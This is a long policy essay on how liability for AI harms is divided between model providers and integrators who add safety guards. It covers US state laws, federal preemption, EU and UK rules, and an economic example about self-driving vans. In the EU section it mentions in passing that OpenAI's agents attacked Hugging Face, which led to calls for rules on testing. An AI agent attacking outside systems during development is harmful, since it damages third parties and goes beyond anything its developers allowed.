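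Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) describes the RISE Act as an alternative to blanket immunity and says professionals would keep their duty to check AI output. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicted objections from several groups, including industry, which might want to redact more, and public-interest groups, which might want faster disclosure. The bill has no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). Its planned effective date, 1 December 2025, passed a year ago.

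### How California's certificate lost its immunity

California came closer than anywhere else to making a certificate a complete defence. The original version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured somebody, the certificate would have been a defence to any claim except intentional misconduct.

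The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) examines this with an example similar to the delivery robot. A developer gets a certificate for a self-driving application and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue either firm, and the most severe penalty for the certifier would be losing its appointment.

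Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update standards faster. Consumer lawyers replied that courts can already take good standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights when a standard is bad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Industry groups opposed the bill too, partly because terms such as "heightened care" were vague and the certifiers' boards might exclude industry.

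In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The presumption was much weaker than the defence because the injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence. It also covered only developers, so a company that merely operated the vehicles would have lost its protection. By July 2026 the presumption had gone too. It is not among the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

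Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, and failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own. An organisation may charge the firm it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

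The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for appointing auditors. An integrator in California therefore probably won't have such an audit to show a jury for some time. When it does, the result should be close to what most American courts do already. If the audit had flagged sharp turns as a risk, the woman could also use it against the integrator.

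The final law does not mention model providers' liability or specify whether an injured person can sue a careless auditor. The first version would have given firms immunity and the certifier no new liability. Leaving out both terms is probably safer while nobody knows how good the audits will be.

### California bars one excuse

Another California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and show that another person or company was at fault.

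The statute changes very little for a guarded robot. Neither the provider nor the integrator can argue that the model turned the robot autonomously, but each can still blame the other. The integrator can also show the jury its certificate, and the statute does not affect indemnities.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had avoided liability by blaming the AI. It found one attempt, by Air Canada, which told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a grieving passenger wrong advice about fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Supporters of the bill wanted to settle the point before companies spent years arguing it in court. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that a judge might exclude any evidence about how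 an AI system worked, and a late amendment clarified that defendants can present other defences.

The law controls what defendants argue, but jurors may still blame the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented cases about generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam. About 36% of them gave some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of these responses, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user.

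Jurors have less reason to criticise a pedestrian knocked over by a robot than someone who fell for a scam. Still, the finding matters wherever a victim's share of the fault reduces her compensation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They would let a model's developer and deployer divide liability between themselves by contract, but other proposals would restrict such contracts.

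### Colorado divides the fault

The Colorado General Assembly has passed a law that includes a rule for dividing liability between a developer and a deployer, but the rule covers only discrimination. The law applies to important decisions that an automated system materially influences, such as those about jobs and credit. It was approved on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Suppose an employer buys a model to rank job applicants and adds a fixed guard that rejects any shortlist on which women do much worse than men. The guard has no rule about age, and the system unlawfully screens out older applicants. A court would divide the fault between the employer and the model's provider, for example 70% to the employer and 30% to the provider. The law does not create joint and several liability, but it leaves in place any that existing law allows.

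The provider is liable only if the employer used the model in a way the provider had intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. An employer that adds a guard would normally still be using the model in one of those ways, so the guard would not remove the provider's liability. Using the model to choose tenants might fall outside them, in which case the provider would not be liable.

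The law voids contract terms that let the provider or the employer pass liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's template, it protects both firms. It makes an exception for a provider that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the model in a way the provider had not intended. Both firms may still buy insurance. Complying with the law is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

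None of this would help the woman with the broken hip, because the law leaves product liability unchanged. But a legislature could adapt the law to cover physical injuries. If one of the firms then went bankrupt, she might recover less than she would under joint and several liability.

### Could Washington override the states?

State AI laws apply only as long as Congress does not override them. In a December 2025 executive order, the president objected to a patchwork of state AI laws and called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits by overriding state laws on developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Proskauer's *White House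 AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reports that the administration wanted Congress to act by the end of the year.

If Congress wrote that request into law in its broadest form, it would protect the model provider from liability more completely than any guard or certificate could. The woman would lose her claim against the provider but might keep one against the integrator, depending largely on how the law defined "developer". The AI LEAD Act's broad definition would include a firm that wrote its own guard. If a law shielding developers used a similar definition, she could be left with only the delivery company to sue.

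Two congressional drafts show how unsettled the question is. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft includes liability provisions, but she has not formally introduced it, and Manatt thinks it unlikely to advance in its current form (*Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

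The House draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of the largest AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Depending on its wording, a freeze on AI statutes could block a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's template while still allowing ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

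Supporters of a national law want companies to face one set of rules instead of different rules in each state. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has much more power to override state laws, and has used it for medical devices.

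### Europe argues over a directive it dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. It would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law.

In October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the rules a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and wanted a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member,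 answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, takes a similar view of the risks from AI agents.

A weakness in Kokalari's argument is that the AI Act does not compensate anybody. But the woman would gain little from a revived negligence law, because she already has strict liability claims under the Product Liability Directive. That law could help her more against the delivery company, which would not normally count as a manufacturer.

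The delivery company might benefit too, since the Product Liability Directive gives it no claim for damage to its own robots. Victims of a model that did harm before anyone sold it might also benefit. Van Sparrentak called for rules on testing after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A guard around a finished product can't prevent that kind of accident, and a law limited to products on the market doesn't cover it.

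### Britain names one responsible entity

Britain has gone furthest in deciding which firm must satisfy the regulator. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving vehicle the government authorises must have an "authorised self-driving entity", one named company responsible for how the vehicle drives and for keeping it safe enough. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to do the job. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator also has duties.

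The Act covers road vehicles, so it would apply if the integrator built self-driving delivery vans instead of pavement robots. If the integrator applied for authorisation and became the named entity, the regulator could demand information from it, fine it or suspend the authorisation, regardless of who trained the model. The integrator could not transfer its duties to the provider by contract, but a contract could require the provider to help with them. The provider could become the named entity itself if it sought authorisation and met the conditions.

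Naming one company means the regulator does not have to work out who in the supply chain was responsible after every crash. But that company may have to answer for a model it cannot fully inspect, so it needs access to the provider's test results before it applies.

Under the Act, a victim can still pursue firms other than the named entity. Under a 2018 statute, the vehicle's insurer normally pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible. An injured pedestrian would not have to prove whether the model or the guard was defective. The insurer would dispute that with the integrator and the provider.

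In Britain, an insurer trying to recover its money from a model provider would argue under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act is based on the EU's first product liability directive, and how it applies to software supplied over the internet is uncertain. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of digital products and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Until Parliament changes the law, it will be clear who is liable to the regulator and fairly clear who is liable to the victim, but doubtful whether the insurer can recover its money from the model provider.

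### The texts compared

The first four rows cover laws that legislatures have passed. The rest are proposals.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Does a certificate or standard protect anyone? | Does adding a guard free the model provider? | Can a contract undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | Not covered | No, but the provider can blame the integrator | Not covered |
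| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, coming into force in stages | Authorisation lets the vehicle drive itself but does not bar injury claims | The regulator deals with the named entity; injury law is separate | Not for duties to the regulator |
| California SB 813 | Passed, in force from 1 January 2027 | An audit is only evidence | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Passed, in force from 1 January 2027, for discrimination only | No | No, if the customer used the model as intended | Mostly not; insurance is allowed |
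| Future of Life Institute's template | No force until a state adopts it | Not by itself | Almost never, if the bill covers the model | Not by an indemnity in the developer's favour; a cap might survive |
| AI LEAD Act | In the Senate, no roll-call vote | Obeying safety law is only evidence | No; the integrator may be the one to leave the case | Not by an unreasonable limit; an indemnity might survive |
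| RISE Act | In the Senate, no co-sponsors | Public disclosure does, if a professional uses the AI | No; the immunity depends on disclosure and a human professional | Not covered |
| White House framework | A request to Congress | Not the basis of the protection | The law itself could free the provider, with or without a guard | Depends on the final text |
| New EU rules on AI liability | Some members of Parliament want them; no text yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

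## Which division of liability would make guarded systems safer?

Making a firm pay helps the victim, but it prevents accidents only if the firm can reduce them and finds that worth the money. The economic study of accident law starts from this idea. In 1970 the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed that, justice aside, accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, of preventing them, and of the courts and insurance that deal with them (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). An older test, from the American judge Learned Hand, treats a firm as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff compared Hand's test with a strict liability test that draws on the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, and preferred the strict liability test.

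Assigning liability to a single cheapest cost avoider works badly for guarded systems. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, so only the one that can do so at lower cost should act. A provider can make dangerous commands rarer and an integrator can catch more of them, but neither can stop them all. The law should therefore encourage every precaution that is worth its cost, whichever firm has to take it.

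### Ten dangerous proposals

Suppose the integrator builds self-driving delivery vans, which have rarer but worse accidents than pavement robots. In a million hours of driving, the model proposes ten dangerous manoeuvres. The guard misses 20% of them, and each miss costs $10 million in deaths, injuries and damage. The expected harm is:

10 × 0.20 × $10 million = $20 million

The provider could retrain the model for $2 million so that it makes only four such proposals. The integrator could improve the guard for $3 million so that it misses only 5%.

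| Who acts | Misses per million hours | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | $20m | $0 | $20m |
| Provider only | 0.8 | $8m | $2m | $10m |
| Integrator only | 0.5 | $5m | $3m | $8m |
| Both | 0.2 | $2m | $5m | $7m |

If only one firm could act, it should be the integrator. But even with the better guard in place, retraining prevents $3 million of harm for $2 million, so both firms should act. If the better guard missed only 3%, retraining would prevent $1.8 million of harm, less than its $2 million cost.

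Suppose the law makes the integrator pay for all the harm. The integrator improves the guard, because spending $3 million saves it $15 million. The provider has no reason to spend anything, so the total is $8 million. The integrator could still pay the provider to retrain. Retraining is worth $3 million to the integrator and costs the provider $2 million, so both firms gain at any price in between, and retraining brings the total down to $7 million.

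An equal split does no better, though it sounds fairer. Once the integrator has improved the guard, retraining saves the provider only $1.5 million, which is less than retraining costs, so the provider doesn't retrain and the total is again $8 million. The total could even be $10 million. If the integrator expects the provider to retrain, improving the guard saves the integrator exactly the $3 million it costs, so the integrator may not improve it.

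No other split works either, because the shares needed add up to more than the whole loss. With the better guard in place, the provider must bear at least two thirds of the loss for retraining to be worth its cost. With the retrained model in place, the integrator must bear at least half for the better guard to be worth its cost. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) finds a similar problem with two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Under strict liability, part of the cost of one firm's extra dumping falls on the other, so both dump too much, with or without joint and several liability. Charging each firm for all the harm it adds would solve this, but together they would then pay more than the victim had lost.

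A negligence rule avoids the problem because a careless firm can face the full cost of its carelessness. Suppose courts expect the provider to retrain and the integrator to improve the guard. A provider that fails to retrain while the integrator complies will owe at least the extra $3 million of harm. An integrator that fails to improve the guard while the provider complies will owe at least $6 million. Both firms do better by complying, and the total is $7 million. Kornhauser and Revesz show that compliance by both firms is the only stable outcome under joint and several liability when the standard is set at the right level and both firms are solvent.

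But if both firms were careful, neither owes anything, and the victims bear the remaining $2 million. The vans also seem $2 an hour cheaper to run than they are, so companies will run too many of them. Shavell identifies this as a general weakness of negligence rules.

Making the integrator strictly liable, with recourse against a careless provider, would solve both problems. The provider would retrain the model to avoid a recourse claim, the integrator would improve the guard to avoid paying for the harm it lets through, and the victims could collect the last $2 million from the integrator. The European directive comes fairly close to this rule by making the integrator liable for any defect in the finished product but the provider liable only for a defective model.

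| Rule | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays for everything | $8m, or $7m if it pays the provider to retrain | Integrator |
| Provider pays for everything | $10m, or $7m if it pays for the better guard | Provider |
| Equal split | $8m, possibly $10m | Both firms |
| Negligence for both | $7m | Victims |
| Integrator strictly liable, with recourse against a careless provider | $7m | Integrator |

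### When the sums stop working

A court can demand only the care it can observe. An expert can measure a guard's miss rate by feeding it recorded dangerous commands, but may never find out how hard the provider's engineers looked for dangerous situations to train on. Shavell notes that firms have a reason to take such hidden care under strict liability but not under negligence. If nobody can verify the retraining, the provider will skip it under negligence, and the total will rise to $8 million.

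A contract runs into the same difficulty, since the integrator will not pay for an improvement it can't check. A year of the guard's logs from one fleet would contain far too few dangerous proposals to tell the old model from the retrained one. Forty vans that each drive ten hours a day cover 146,000 hours a year, in which the old model would make about 1.5 dangerous proposals and the retrained one about 0.6. The provider could compare the models much faster by collecting logs from all its customers.

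Victims must also prove that the carelessness caused their accident. Retraining would have removed six of the ten dangerous proposals, so there is a 60% chance that it would have prevented any particular accident. A court that requires a probability above 50% will hold the provider liable. If retraining removed only four of the ten, the provider would never be liable, even if retraining was well worth its price. Shavell (1983) argues in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* that a firm should instead pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. With the better guard, a careless provider would then pay 60% of $5 million, or $3 million, which equals the harm that its carelessness added.

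Insolvency does more damage. If the integrator has $1 million of insurance for each accident and no other money, the better guard costs $3 million but saves the integrator and its insurer at most $1.5 million, so the integrator will keep the old guard under either strict liability or negligence. If the provider is also free of liability, the total is $20 million.

Joint and several liability helps in this case, because a solvent provider that must cover the other $9 million per accident will retrain the model and even pay for the better guard. But Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leaves the other with such a large bill that it also acts as if it had nothing to lose. This happens more easily when each firm may owe the whole loss than when it owes only its share, so neither rule is always better.

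Bargaining power matters because the integrator may need to persuade the provider to retrain the model. A provider with thousands of customers on standard terms may refuse to negotiate with one of them. Retraining also improves the model for every customer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A powerful provider can also undo the negligence result by getting the integrator to indemnify it. Carelessness then costs the provider nothing, and the total goes back to $8 million. A low cap on recourse can have the same effect. This is probably the best economic argument for voiding such terms, as some of the recent bills would.

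### Control or knowledge?

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes that each party be liable for the decisions it controlled. Hilbert divides an AI system into five layers: the goal its developers set, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and supervision afterwards. A court would ask which decisions are attributable to each party, whether those decisions caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the fault each party therefore bears. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with very many sides. Its maker chooses the odds but not the result of any one roll, so it is responsible for the odds and for warning people about them.

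Guardrails belong to the deployment layer, so the missing rule about sharp turns would add to the integrator's share of liability, while a high rate of swerving would add to the provider's. If the integrator removed safeguards that the provider had built in, the provider's share would shrink. This approach is attractive because it gives each firm a reason to look after the part it can change.

Blaming a single layer is difficult because an accident in a guarded system usually takes two failures, a dangerous proposal and a guard that misses it. In the example, the total cost would be $8 million if courts blamed the last layer and held the integrator liable for everything, and $10 million if they blamed the layer where the trouble began and held the provider liable instead. Hilbert accepts that some contributions are impossible to separate and would apply joint and several liability to them,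 which might cover most cases involving a guarded model.

Other arguments depend on what each party knows. One reason to make the provider liable is that only it has the training data and the full test results, while a reason to make the integrator liable is that only it knows the vehicle and the streets. The integrator's knowledge is also partly why American law protects suppliers of non-defective parts from liability.

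In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) accept both points. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and users may not know about the failures, partly because suppliers keep such information confidential. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined, so no one party knows them all. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Their subject is regulation, not compensation. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research.

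A provider can share what it knows about its model much more easily than it can share control of it. Suppose the provider claims that the model makes one dangerous proposal per million hours, when the true number is ten. A sensible integrator who believed the claim would not buy the better guard, because it would seem to prevent only $1.5 million of harm for $3 million. The real harm would then stay at $20 million. If the integrator had known the true rate and bought the guard, the total cost would have been $8 million, including the guard. The provider's private knowledge is therefore a strong reason to make it liable for hiding failures, but a weaker reason to make it pay for all the harm that gets past the guard.

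### Rules that bind only the integrator

Certifying the guard imposes requirements on the integrator and usually none on the provider. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how requirements like these can make a product less safe. In its model, a general-purpose developer first brings a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist then adds more before it goes on sale. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. The model covers minimum safety levels set by a regulator, not liability.

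In the simplest example, the firms reach a safety level of 0.5 without any rules. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, which the firms already exceed. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. If they share revenue equally, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero, and the specialist does all the work needed to reach 0.49 and loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of the model, some weak minimum will always backfire as long as both firms get part of the revenue.

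Setting minimums for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles, and with equal shares each firm's profit rises by a third. Both firms would have gained from more effort even without a rule, but the specialist would then have done better by cutting back once the developer had invested.

The economic model doesn't fit a guard exactly. It adds the two firms' contributions together, whereas a guard removes a percentage of the dangerous proposals it receives. It also assumes that buyers pay more for safety, but real buyers may be unable to judge it. Still, the van example has a similar weakness. Retraining prevents $12 million of harm behind the old guard but only $3 million behind the better one, so a provider that knows every customer must fit a certified guard has less reason to improve its AI model. A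 regulator could counter this by also setting a maximum rate of dangerous proposals for the AI model.

### How people divide fault

Negligence and Hilbert's approach both require someone to decide how much each party was at fault, and in America that is often a jury. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues offers some evidence on how people do this. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

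The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and, in the first round only, the AI itself. In a third round they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money, and a calculator showed them what each party might have to pay.

The study's two estimates of how often the AI's blame moved to the victim or user, 73% and 27%, differ because some of the movement was arithmetic. When the AI was removed as an option, the remaining shares still had to add up to 100%. The lower figure counts only answers in which participants assigned the victim or user more fault than that arithmetic explains. For example, one participant who had given the AI 15% later raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

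Learning the legal rules made much less difference. Some of the rules set a threshold at which liability changes sharply. Under one, for example, a defendant may owe the whole loss once its fault reaches 51%. Telling people about a threshold increased the share of answers on the side that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points, and none of the four rules had a clear effect on its own. One participant, however, raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, justifying this with an assumption that the case did not support.

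The results give some support to the idea that parties with more control over a harm receive more of the fault. In 84% of second-round comparisons, the party with more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault as the party with less. The exact shares were much harder to predict. When two parties had the same duty and ability, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

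A provider and an integrator could easily be such a pair, but the study treated the developer and deployer as one party. It also did not vary whether the AI had a guard or a certificate, so it offers no evidence on whether a certificate would move blame from one firm to the other. The participants decided alone, while real jurors deliberate.

The provider's share of liability could determine whether it retrains the van's model. Suppose the integrator has improved the guard, and a provider that skips retraining would owe only the share of the $5 million loss that a jury assigns to it. Skipping retraining would save the provider money if it expects to owe a third of the loss, but not if it expects to owe half.
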